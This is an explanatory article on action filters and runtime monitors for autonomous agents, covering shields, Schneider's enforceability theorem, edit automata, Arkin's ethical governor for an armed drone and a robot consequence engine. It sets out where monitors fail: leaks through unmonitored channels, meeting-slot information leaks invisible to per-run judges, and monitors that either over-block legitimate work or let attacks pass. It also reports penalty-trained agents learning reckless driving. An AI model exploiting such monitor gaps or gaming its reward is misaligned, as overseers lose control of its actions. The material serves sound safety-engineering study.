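# Filtering an autonomous agent's actions against stated requirements

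## How a filter between planning and acting works

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that pursues a task by choosing its own actions, without a person approving each one. Examples include a delivery drone and a language model that books travel by sending commands to websites. Engineers often add a separate component, called a filter, that checks each action the agent proposes against stated requirements before the action takes effect. The filter then permits, blocks or changes the action.

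This kind of filter has different names in different fields. Control engineers call it a safety filter, machine-learning researchers a shield, security specialists a reference monitor, and developers of language models a guardrail. These ideas overlap enough that Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, could use the control engineers' scheme to build guardrails for language-model agents. They tested the guardrails on simulated driving and online shopping.

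A filter separates checking actions from proposing them. The planner, which proposes actions, may be a large neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, while the filter can be small enough to verify. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) points out that the safety guarantee then depends very little on the learning algorithm's inner workings. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) shows that, in principle, a planner that doesn't account for safety can perform as well behind an ideal filter as the best controller that respects the requirement. The paper adds that nobody can compute the ideal filter for most real robots, so engineers use approximations that block more actions than necessary.

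### The loop and its parts

At each step, the agent observes its surroundings and the planner proposes an action. The planner may be a search program, a policy learned by trial and error, or a language model. The filter checks the proposal before the agent acts. If the proposal passes, the agent carries it out, its surroundings change, and the loop starts again.

The filter needs a requirement and a model of the world to make the check. The requirement is a stated condition on the agent's behaviour, such as "never hit a building". The model lists the states that may follow each action in each state. A state describes the situation in as much detail as the requirement calls for, so this model can be much coarser than the one the planner needs. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a drone carrying a parcel between buildings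 in a wind. The filter's model can omit the temperature and even the drone's destination, since neither affects whether the drone hits a building.

A language-model agent usually acts through a tool call, a structured request to run a command or use an outside service. In the design described by *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), a monitor holds the call, computes the state that the call would produce, and applies the policy to that state. If the policy forbids it, the monitor discards that state and sends the agent an explanation so that the agent can try something else. Otherwise the call runs, and the computed state becomes the current one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a similar design in which the monitor can also alter an outgoing web request, for instance by adding a password that the agent never handles.

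The remaining part is the fallback, which is what the agent does when the filter blocks its proposal or permits no action at all. A drone might land and a car might brake. Most guardrails for language models refuse, but Pandya and colleagues object that refusing is not always safe, because if an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, refusing to steer causes a crash.

### Three designs, and the penalty as an alternative

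Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort filters by how they change the planner's choice.

Masking removes the forbidden options before the planner chooses. Suppose a planner would go forward with probability 0.6, left with 0.3 and back with 0.1, but going forward is forbidden. The mask sets the probability of "forward" to zero and rescales the others to add up to one, which gives 0.75 for left and 0.25 for back. The planner still makes the final choice, but the filter must work out the permitted actions in advance, which is impractical when an action can be any string of text.

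In replacement, the planner chooses any action and the filter then checks it. A permitted action goes through unchanged. The filter replaces a forbidden action with a fixed fallback, a random permitted action or, if the planner supplies a ranked list, the highest-ranked action that passes. This design is the easiest to add to an existing agent because the planner needs no modification and, as Alshiekh and colleagues remark, no information that a filter is present.

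Projection also acts after the planner has chosen, but it picks the permitted action nearest to the one proposed. If the planner proposes a steering angle of 12 degrees and the limit at that moment is 8, the car steers 8. This works well for angles and speeds, but it often makes no sense for separate options, because there is no obvious way to measure which permitted action is nearest to "delete the file". When Krasowski and colleagues tested all three designs on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone, none broke the safety requirement, and replacement gave the best task performance on average.

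Instead of using a filter, many designers put a penalty in the planner's objective, subtracting points for each violation and leaving the planner to maximise the total. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of test environments for learning agents, illustrates the risk with a car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the pay is high enough, the car profits most by driving recklessly. OpenAI reports seeing this in agents it trained without constraints.

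Suppose a planner loses 100 points for a collision, and a short cut earns 30 extra points but ends in a collision one time in five. The expected penalty is 20 points, so the planner takes the short cut. A penalty of 200 would deter it, but not if the short cut earned 50 points at the same risk. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) accordingly treats the weight on a violation as its "price". With a filter, the reward makes no difference if the short cut is not a permitted action. Even a well-chosen penalty can fail, because the planner acts on its own estimate of future reward, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this estimate may be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations.

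Trial and error sometimes cannot find the right penalty weight, because no weight gives the right answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε, exactly at the limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty of weight c changes the problem to minimising cos x + c·sin x. For every c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x equals 1 and exceeds the limit. For every c above 1, it is at x = 0, which respects the limit but makes cos x as large as it can be. At c = 1, the two ends tie.

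Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences. Penalties are practical because they need no model of the world, but the agent learns what is dangerous from experience, which includes committing violations. Constrained training improves on a fixed penalty by adjusting it until the agent meets a target, such as an acceptable collision rate. But that target applies to an average over many runs, and the method can't stop a particular collision that is about to happen.

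### Safety properties and liveness properties

Filters suit safety properties, but not every requirement. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the front door being unlocked while the house is empty. A violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing later can repair it. Alshiekh and colleagues define safety properties in terms of traces, where a trace is the sequence of actions and observations in one run of the agent. Every trace that violates a safety property has a finite opening part after which no continuation can satisfy the property.

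A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the borrowed ladder eventually goes back to the neighbour". No finite part of the trace can prove a violation, because the ladder may still go back later. Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property. "The ladder goes back by Sunday" is violated if the ladder has not gone back by the end of Sunday.

A filter can enforce a safety property by stopping the action that would complete the violation, but no single action completes the violation of a liveness property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a filter that steps in to bring about the good event may be acting too early, since the agent might have done so on its own a little later. The filter can still keep the good event possible, for example by preventing the drone from draining its battery before it arrives. *Kairos* (2026), which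 presents a monitor for language-model agents, states that a monitor that can only release or refuse an action can enforce only safety properties, a result based on a proof by the computer scientist Fred Schneider.

### Misses and false blocks

A filter can err by letting through a forbidden action, called a miss, or by stopping an acceptable one, called a false block. The miss rate is the share of forbidden actions the filter lets through, and the false block rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops.

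The miss rate and the false-block rate mean little without each other. A filter that permits every action has no false blocks but gives no protection, while one that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero but leaves the agent unable to do anything. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot can avoid every collision by never moving, and that early self-driving cars would sometimes take the motorway exit after failing to find a gap they could prove safe.

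Low error rates can also mislead when forbidden actions are rare. Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are forbidden, and the filter misses 5 per cent of forbidden actions and stops 5 per cent of acceptable ones. It stops 19 of the forbidden actions and 49 of the 980 acceptable ones. This means 49 of its 68 interventions are mistakes, and a person who reviews them will soon expect a false alarm.

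Some filters can be limited to one kind of error. Krasowski and colleagues require a check that never passes an unsafe action but may reject a safe one it cannot verify. Engineers then try to make such filters block fewer safe actions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters, each with its own safety guarantee, by the states in which they leave the planner's action unchanged. Other settings do not allow filters to be limited in this way. Whether an email is authorised may depend on where its contents came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which is not specified in advance. *Kairos* concludes that a monitor limited to yes or no must then lean towards refusing legitimate work or towards letting attacks through.

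### A robot in a corridor

Checking whether the next step breaks a rule is not enough. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, A to E. Cell E is the top of a staircase, and the requirement is that the robot never enters it. The robot can move back one cell, wait, step forward one cell, or dash, which carries it forward one or two cells depending on how well its wheels grip. A wall behind A stops it from moving back from there. The floor of D slopes towards the stairs and is so smooth that a robot in D slides into E whatever it does.

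| Robot is in | Back leads to | Wait leads to | Step leads to | Dash leads to | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | B | B or C | all four |
| B | A | B | C | C or D | back, wait, step |
| C | B | C | D | D or E | back, wait |
| D | E | E | E | E | none |

A filter that looks only one move ahead checks whether the next cell is E. When the robot is in C, the filter permits a step forward into D, because that step breaks no rule. Once the robot is in D, every action breaks the rule, so the filter can't permit any of them.

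A sound filter therefore uses the safe set W, which contains the states from which the agent can keep meeting the requirement forever by choosing suitable actions. To find W here, we start with the four cells that obey the rule, A, B, C and D. We remove D because every action there leads to E. We then check the remaining cells again and keep all three, because a robot in A, B or C can wait where it is. This gives W = {A, B, C}. Algorithms carry out the same elimination for models with millions of states.

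An action is permitted in a state s if every possible successor lies in W. In cell B, the filter blocks a dash because it could end in D, even though it could also end harmlessly in C. Each state in W has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action keeps the robot in W. By induction, a robot that starts in W and takes only permitted actions never reaches the stairs, however long it runs and whatever its planner proposes.

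A physical system can also reach a state where it has broken no rule but can no longer avoid breaking one. Hsu and colleagues describe a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank that must stay below 100 litres and whose inlet valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds. Up to 2 litres flow in each second and none may flow out, so opening the valve can add 6 litres. Their filter therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, even if the tank is still below its limit.

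A weak fallback makes the usable part of the safe set smaller. Suppose a robot waiting in C may creep into D, and the filter's only fallback is to wait. Backing out of C would still be safe, but because the filter can only make the robot wait, it must keep the robot in A and B. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) makes the general point that a poor fallback does not undermine the guarantee if the filter correctly predicts when the fallback will work, but the filter has to intervene more often.

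### What a guarantee depends on

The proof for the corridor holds only under four conditions, and each can fail in practice.

The requirement must express what the people who wrote it meant. "Never enter E" does not forbid running into a person standing in B. For language-model agents, a gap between the intended and stated requirement often appears when someone turns a written policy into code. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of such systems, observe that executable rules are correct only if the translation preserves the intended restriction. They also note that permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it on. A filter whose rules cover only reading has no basis for blocking the message.

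The filter's model of the world must be right. If someone polishes the corridor floor and an ordinary step now sometimes carries the robot two cells, a filter whose model still assumes one cell per step will permit a step from B that can end in D. Krasowski and colleagues ask for a model that includes everything the real system can do, since missing outcomes lead to misses. They allow the model to include more, although the extra outcomes lead to false blocks. In response to the complaint that guarantees promise absolute safety, Hsu and colleagues point out that a guarantee holds only under its stated operating conditions, such as weather, time of day and type of road.

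The filter also needs the true current state. If a sensor reports B while the robot is in C, the filter permits a step forward and the robot slides down the stairs, even though the rule and the model are both correct. Similarly, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a filter can keep a car out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the vision system has recognised the object ahead.

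Lastly, every action must pass through the filter. In the corridor, a remote control that drives the wheels directly would void the proof. Security specialists call this condition complete mediation. Zhou and Zhang explain that it is hard to meet with language-model agents because a single action can set off effects in several tools, in other agents and in outside services. A check on the tool call may not cover what the tool does next. Some systems therefore intercept the browser's web requests or restrict the process in which the tool runs. *Kairos* places its monitor on the host machine, at the layer that handles input and output, and runs it on every event in both directions.

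## Which requirements a monitor can enforce: Schneider's theorem

Even a filter with a correct model, accurate sensors and a check on every action cannot enforce every requirement. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied a simple filter that can intervene only by halting a program. Security researchers call this filter a monitor. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties. Later work found that giving the monitor more powers, or taking some away, changed the set of requirements it could enforce.

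### The monitor and its automaton

Schneider's monitor runs alongside a program and intercepts each action before it takes effect. It either allows the action or permanently halts the program. Firewalls and the file access controls in operating systems work this way. The monitor can keep a record of past actions, but it has no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider's definition excludes compilers and other tools that analyse a program's code in advance, because they can draw conclusions about runs that have not happened.

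Schneider describes the monitor's decisions with a security automaton. This consists of a set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each action. If the rule gives no next state, the monitor halts the program. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Here is a version for an agent that must send no message after reading a confidential file:

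| Current state | Agent reads a confidential file | Agent sends a message | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | go to Exposed | stay in Clean | stay in Clean |
| Exposed | stay in Exposed | no next state, so halt | stay in Exposed |

Suppose the agent is preparing an offer for a customer. In one run it emails the customer a question, then reads a confidential price list, then saves a draft. The automaton stays in Clean after the email, moves to Exposed when the agent reads the price list, and stays there when the agent saves the draft. The monitor allows all three actions.

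In another run, the agent reads the price list, saves a draft and then tries to email it. The automaton is already in Exposed, so the monitor halts the agent before the email goes out. The remaining trace, a read followed by a save, obeys the requirement. The monitor would also have halted the agent if the email had said only "Thank you for your call", because the automaton records that the agent has read the file but not what the message contains.

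Two states are enough here, but other requirements need more. A spending limit, for example, needs a running total, which can take any number of values. Schneider therefore allows his automata to have infinitely many states, although he expects the policies of real systems to need only modest memory. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for language-model agents, turns a policy into a finite automaton closely related to the security automaton. It advances the automaton at each tool call and denies any call without a matching transition. It also stores details of completed calls so that a rule about a later call can refer to an earlier one.

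### Why such a monitor enforces only safety properties

Schneider first defines a requirement broadly as any condition on the set of all traces a system can produce. He then narrows the definition by considering what information is available to the monitor.

The monitor observes a single run, so it can only test that run's trace. P(σ) means that trace σ passes the test. The system meets the requirement if P(σ) holds for every trace σ it can produce. The monitor cannot enforce a requirement that can't be expressed as a test on individual traces.

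The monitor also cannot rely on what the program will do next. Suppose the trace so far, τ, fails the test, but some longer trace that begins with τ would pass. The program might stop at τ, making it the final trace. The monitor must therefore prevent τ, which also prevents the longer trace. So for an enforceable requirement, if P(τ) is false, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.

Finally, if an endless trace σ fails the test, the monitor must reject it after finitely many actions. So if P(σ) is false, then P is already false for some finite prefix of σ.

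These observations together give the theorem. If a trace violates an enforceable requirement, some finite opening part of it fails the test, and so does every continuation of that part. Enforceable requirements therefore meet the definition of a safety property.

The theorem implies that several monitors can run together, each enforcing its own requirement, without undoing one another's work. This is because a monitor only removes traces, and removing traces from a system cannot make it violate a safety property. For the same reason, a monitor that enforces a stricter requirement also enforces the original one. Schneider warns against making a requirement too strict, since the strictest requirement permits no traces.

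### Answers that may never come, and secrets that show only in comparison

"Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce it. If an agent has left a request unanswered for a million actions, halting it guarantees that no answer will come, but if the monitor lets the agent continue, the agent may never answer.

Schneider uses an example from electronic commerce to show how closely a monitor can approximate the requirement that a seller provide a service once a customer has paid for it. After the payment, the monitor can halt the seller's program if the program tries to do anything except provide the service. But the monitor cannot make the program provide the service, so the program can stop after taking the money.

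A monitor also cannot enforce many requirements about information flow, because no single run is enough to judge them. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that arranges meetings. Its user allows it to reveal when they are free or busy, but not why. Suppose the slots at 10 and 11 are both free, and the assistant offers 10 when another slot holds an ordinary meeting but 11 when that slot holds a confidential job interview. Both messages offer a free slot and neither mentions the interview, but someone who knows the assistant's habits could work out from an offer of 11 that the interview exists.

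A monitor that observes only the second run has no basis for stopping it, because a compliant assistant might always offer 11. Pandey and colleagues prove that if a monitor judges runs one at a time and never stops a compliant one, it detects no violations of this kind. The proof holds however the monitor makes its decisions, so a more capable judge model would not help.

They also tested nine language models as judges, with 30 trials each. Eight approved every action when they checked the runs step by step. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked something in 3 trials, but it also did so in 1 of 30 trials where the assistant leaked nothing. When the same models could compare the two runs, eight detected the leak every time, and Llama 4 Maverick detected it in 17 trials. The scenarios were small and artificial, but most of the judges could recognise the leak in them once they had the information they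 needed.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on a whole set of traces. Hyperproperties can come from secrecy, but a limit on the average response time over all runs is also one, because a slow run may be acceptable if most of the others are fast. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, adds robustness, which also depends on how runs relate to one another.

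Designers can avoid the problem by enforcing a stricter safety property instead. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) describes replacing an information-flow requirement with a limit on access. The automaton for confidential files works similarly, since an agent that sends no messages after reading a secret cannot leak it by message. The stricter property raises the false block rate. Pandey and colleagues point to an alternative that changes the agent's input. If the component that writes the offer receives only the free and busy times, the reason for an appointment cannot affect what it writes.

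### Monitors that hold back and insert actions

Schneider's monitor can only halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a more powerful monitor called an edit automaton. This monitor can suppress an action while the program continues as if the action had happened, and it can insert actions of its own.

Under their definition of enforcement, the monitor's output must obey the requirement (soundness), and a trace that already obeys it must come out unchanged (transparency). Without transparency, a monitor that blocked everything would count as enforcing the requirement.

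Suppose a bookkeeping program must eventually run an audit if it does anything at all. It makes two transfers and then runs the audit. After the first transfer the trace violates the requirement, but a later audit would fix the violation, so the requirement is not a safety property. A monitor that can only halt would have to stop the program at the first transfer. An edit automaton instead holds both transfers in a queue and releases them, in order, when the program reaches the audit. If the program never reaches an audit, the transfers never take effect and the observable trace is empty, which satisfies the requirement. Databases use the same idea when they make a group of changes visible only once all of them are complete.

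Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for a class of requirements called renewal properties. A requirement belongs to this class if an endless trace obeys it exactly when infinitely many of the trace's finite opening parts do. The monitor releases its queue each time the trace so far obeys the requirement. If this happens infinitely often, every action is eventually released. Otherwise, the output ends at the last point where the trace obeyed the requirement. The theorem also assumes that the empty trace obeys the requirement and that a program can check any finite trace. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, including the audit rule.

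A monitor still cannot enforce the rule that every request eventually gets an answer if requests can overlap. Suppose the program answers every request, but a new one always arrives before it answers the previous one. Although the run obeys the rule, at least one request is always outstanding, so the monitor never releases the queue. Ligatti and colleagues make this argument with programs that open and close resources, and they note that the difficulty disappears if there is only one resource.

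Even where the method works, it delays actions, and in a bad run they may never take effect. In the example above, the monitor does not cause an audit to happen; it only ensures that no transfer goes through without one. The method also assumes that the monitor can convincingly pretend an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide to undo the sending. Inserting an action can also fail, for example if it needs a secret key that the monitor does not have.

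These assumptions fit language-model agents poorly, because such agents often choose their next step after reading the result of the last one. If a monitor holds back a web search, it has no result to give the agent. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) therefore studies monitors that must decide on each tool call before it takes irreversible effect. His example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation comes. A monitor that must decide immediately may be wrong either way, because a payment it allows may never be confirmed, and a payment it blocks might have been. Ray proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, even with perfect information and the ability to replace one action with another.

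### Deadlines and other events that a monitor cannot prevent

Schneider's theorem does not imply that a monitor can enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The time limit makes this a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the program halts. If the limit were a number of program steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

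Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into an exact condition. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and merely observable ones, which it can only record. A clock tick is merely observable, and so is a failed attempt to log in. They again require the monitor to be sound and transparent, and they prove that it can enforce a requirement if and only if three things are true:

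- Every trace that violates the requirement has a finite opening part that ends in a controllable action and that no continuation can repair.
- A program can decide, for any finite trace, whether it is the opening part of some trace that obeys the requirement.
- The empty trace obeys the requirement.

In practice, the condition on controllable actions is usually the hard one to meet. Basin and colleagues illustrate it with two rules about time. One forbids logging in for three time units after a failed attempt. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the passing of time, but it can enforce the rule because only a login can break it, and the monitor can prevent logins. It counts the time units after each failure and refuses any login that comes too early.

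The other rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. After a request and three ticks, the rule still holds, because the delivery could come now. If another tick comes first, the program breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick. The last action the monitor could control was the request, when the program still had all three time units to deliver. Halting the program would only ensure that it never delivers. The monitor could refuse every request, but it would not be transparent, because it would also stop runs in which the delivery would have arrived on time.

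Many filters for physical systems give up transparency for this reason. The water tank filter described earlier refuses to open the valve at 95 litres, even though an inflow of 1 litre per second would raise the level only to 98, which is within the limit. The filter can control whether the valve opens but not how fast water then flows in, so it enforces a stricter rule about the valve.

A monitor that can cause actions can also enforce some deadlines. In *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), Hublet, Lima and colleagues built one for data-protection rules, such as a requirement that a company delete a person's data within 30 days of a request. If the company's software has not deleted the data, the monitor orders the deletion just before the clock tick that would complete the violation. This works because the monitor can cause the deletion, whereas it could not enforce a delivery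 deadline for a parcel that a courier has lost.

The monitor must also be fast enough. Hublet and colleagues require the time t between clock ticks to satisfy

t > s + 2c + e,

where s is the longest time the system needs to report its actions and carry out the monitor's commands, c is the longest time a message takes between the system and the monitor, and e is the longest time the monitor needs to decide. If these are 10, 5 and 20 milliseconds, the ticks must be more than 40 milliseconds apart.

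### The right requirement and the finished task

All these theorems take the requirement as given. If a company forbids its agent to send confidential data by email but forgets about shared folders, a monitor can enforce the rule perfectly while the agent leaks the data through one. Schneider similarly points out that his example automaton captures "no messages after reading a file" only if its definition of sending covers every way the program can send a message, and some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. He suggests deriving consequences from the formal rule, or trying it on sample cases, and comparing the results with what people intended.

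*Tether* (2026), a policy engine for language-model agents, automates part of this work. The policy in its experiments has 24 rules and many exemptions, and a person could easily overlook a gap between them. The user states a property that the policy should guarantee, and a language model searches for either a proof or a sequence of actions that would violate it. The proof assistant Lean then checks any proof and rejects it if it is wrong. The user still has to think of the property, so if nobody asks whether data can leave through a shared folder, the proof will not cover that case.

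The theorems also do not address whether the agent finishes its task. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database, and a monitor halts it halfway through because its next step is forbidden. The trace obeys the requirement, but the company's records are now split between two systems. Transparency does not prevent this, because it covers only runs that would have obeyed the requirement from start to finish. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and enforcement methods, finds that most existing systems verify the safety of individual actions, and that none reliably extends this to whole tasks at a realistic scale.

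## Rules of war as constraints: Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to take requirements for an armed robot from the laws of war. These laws require an attacker to tell combatants from civilians (distinction), to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain (proportionality) and to use force only for a military purpose (necessity). *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a filter between the planner and the weapons of a simulated armed drone. The filter's name comes from the governor that keeps a steam engine within its safe speed.

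### One decision, step by step

When the planner proposes an attack, the governor first gathers evidence. One module combines the sensor data, the map of the mission area and the details of the attack into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission's orders allow attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility".

The governor then retrieves the active constraints. People write these by hand, whereas some later filters learn what to forbid from text or examples. Each constraint is a record with seven fields, shown here with a rule that protects cultural landmarks:

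| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | Label for human readers | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Text of the law or order | Bars attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
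| Classification | Class, such as proportionality, that sets the order of checking | None given |
| Logical form | Condition that the program evaluates | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

One database holds rules from the laws of war, and another holds the rules of engagement, which are the orders on the use of force for a particular mission. The design requires "two-key permission" for any change to the first database.

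The governor checks the prohibitions first. If the logical form of any active prohibition is true, it blocks the attack. Otherwise it checks the obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", and blocks the attack unless at least one of them is true. An obligation therefore works as a further condition for permission, and the drone leaves a lawful target alone without an order to attack it.

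The governor then weighs the expected harm against the military necessity of the target, which the mission's planners rate from 1 to 5. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries every release position that would destroy the target and discards those that violate a prohibition. It estimates the damage to buildings and the number of casualties for each remaining position, and keeps the position with the least harm. A table sets the limit on collateral damage for each level of necessity: none at 1, low at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. If the harm exceeds the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is left, it blocks the attack.

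After the governor blocks an action, the drone resumes its mission, and the governor sends the planner the constraint that caused the block so that the planner can try something else. The drone can always fall back on holding fire, because that violates none of the prohibitions.

### Two attacks in the simulator

Arkin and colleagues describe two demonstration scenarios in detail. They set the planner to attack every enemy target it identified so that the governor would have something to block. Military necessity was 2 in both scenarios.

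In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The planner orders an attack. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition in the table above applies and the governor blocks the attack.

In the other scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack itself, and the obligation to engage convoys applies, so the governor searches for a release position. It rejects one from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital. It eventually finds one that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The table allows low collateral damage at necessity 2, so the governor permits the attack.

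If someone had rated the convoy's necessity at 1, the table would have forbidden the same attack. The result also depends on how the rules treat distance. Being near a cemetery was enough to protect the soldiers at the funeral, but the hospital near the convoy affected only the choice of release position. A programmer has to decide which buildings rule out an attack nearby, and within what distance.

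### Correct logic, uncertain inputs

The demonstrations show that the program applied its rules as written, but not that it would comply with the laws of war, because the simulator supplied the facts. Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the scenarios provided the information about targets up front. Arkin and colleagues themselves call accurate identification of targets "a major assumption".

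The governor's design allows for uncertainty. The perception system gives each target a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty, which must reach a threshold set before the mission. Suppose the threshold is 95 per cent and the drone attacks 100 targets, each with exactly that certainty. Even if the certainties are accurate and the governor applies every rule correctly, about five of the targets will not be combatants. If the perception system is overconfident, there will be more.

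Proportionality is harder still, because no sensor can measure how many civilian lives a military gain is worth. The prototype replaces this judgement with a table whose values its designers call purely hypothetical. Nallur (2020) concludes in a survey of the field, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportional.

Critics of autonomous weapons made both points early. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, argued that robots could neither tell combatants from civilians nor ensure a proportionate response. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) predicted that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and necessity, even with compliance mechanisms of the kind roboticists had proposed. A later Human Rights Watch report added that such weapons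 could not pick up subtle cues in human behaviour. The gaps in the 2009 prototype support the objection to that prototype, but they are weaker evidence for a prediction about every future system.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argued that robots should be judged against human soldiers rather than against perfection. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, and it feels no fear or anger. Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or needlessly destroying their property, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured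 or killed an innocent noncombatant.

These figures are strong evidence that human compliance is poor, but they mostly concern deliberate abuse. A machine without anger might avoid such abuse and still mistake a farmer for a fighter. Settling the comparison would require measuring how often soldiers and robots attack the wrong people under the same conditions, which the simulated scenarios do not do. Arkin lists better identification of targets among the "daunting problems remaining", along with turning the law into rules a machine can use.

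Arkin (2015) later proposed limiting such weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding the edge of a demilitarised zone, with human soldiers present. He excluded counterinsurgencies, where robots are more likely to meet civilians. A weapon that misidentifies its target is less likely to hit a civilian when few are nearby. Arkin supported a moratorium until researchers know whether the technology can reduce civilian deaths, while Sharkey (2012) proposed a route to prohibition.

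Some objections would remain even with better sensors. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. He still considers such targeting wrong because it fails to show proper respect for the humanity of the enemy.

### Checking a robot's choices exhaustively

Unlike a drone, which can always hold fire, a robot that looks after people may do harm by doing nothing. Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a filter called a consequence engine for such cases. It simulates each action open to the robot and scores the predicted result for everyone involved. In their example, being safe scores 0, a collision scores 4 and falling into a hole scores 10. If some actions are safer for humans than others, the engine selects the safest, even if the robot must abandon its own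 task or bump into someone.

The Bristol group tested the idea with small wheeled robots, some of which played humans heading for a hole. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports that the robot always saved a single "human". When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

Tests like these cover only the runs that someone tries. Dennis and colleagues therefore rewrote the engine to use model checking, an exhaustive search of a system's possible states. The search requires a finite number of states, so they replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

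The search proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that both humans stayed safe, because the second fell into the hole with a probability of about 72 per cent, although the first never did. The robot could not detect any danger until the humans moved, and by then it had gone to a far corner near its goal, with the hole between it and the second human. Dennis and colleagues proved a weaker property, that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, that human never falls in.

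They also checked the engine separately from the grid. A test program offered it four actions, each with a prediction made up of any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. This gives 16 possible predictions for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations in all. In every combination, the engine selected an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if all the other actions were also predicted to do so.

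This proof covers how the engine chooses between predictions, but not whether the predictions are right. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine can be only as good as its simulator, and that it relies on priorities that someone sets in advance. They add that it simulates only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless action that leaves only harmful ones for the next step. The one-move filter in the corridor failed the same way when it let the robot step onto the sloping floor.

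Setting priorities in advance can go wrong even in a simple case. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that was supposed to evacuate people during a fire. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. In a simplified version of the program, people's safety was worth +10, and having the lights on was worth −1 because it used electricity. At night, people needed the lights to find their way out. The program therefore counted the lights as a bad effect used to achieve a good one and ruled out the evacuation, even though the total value was +9.

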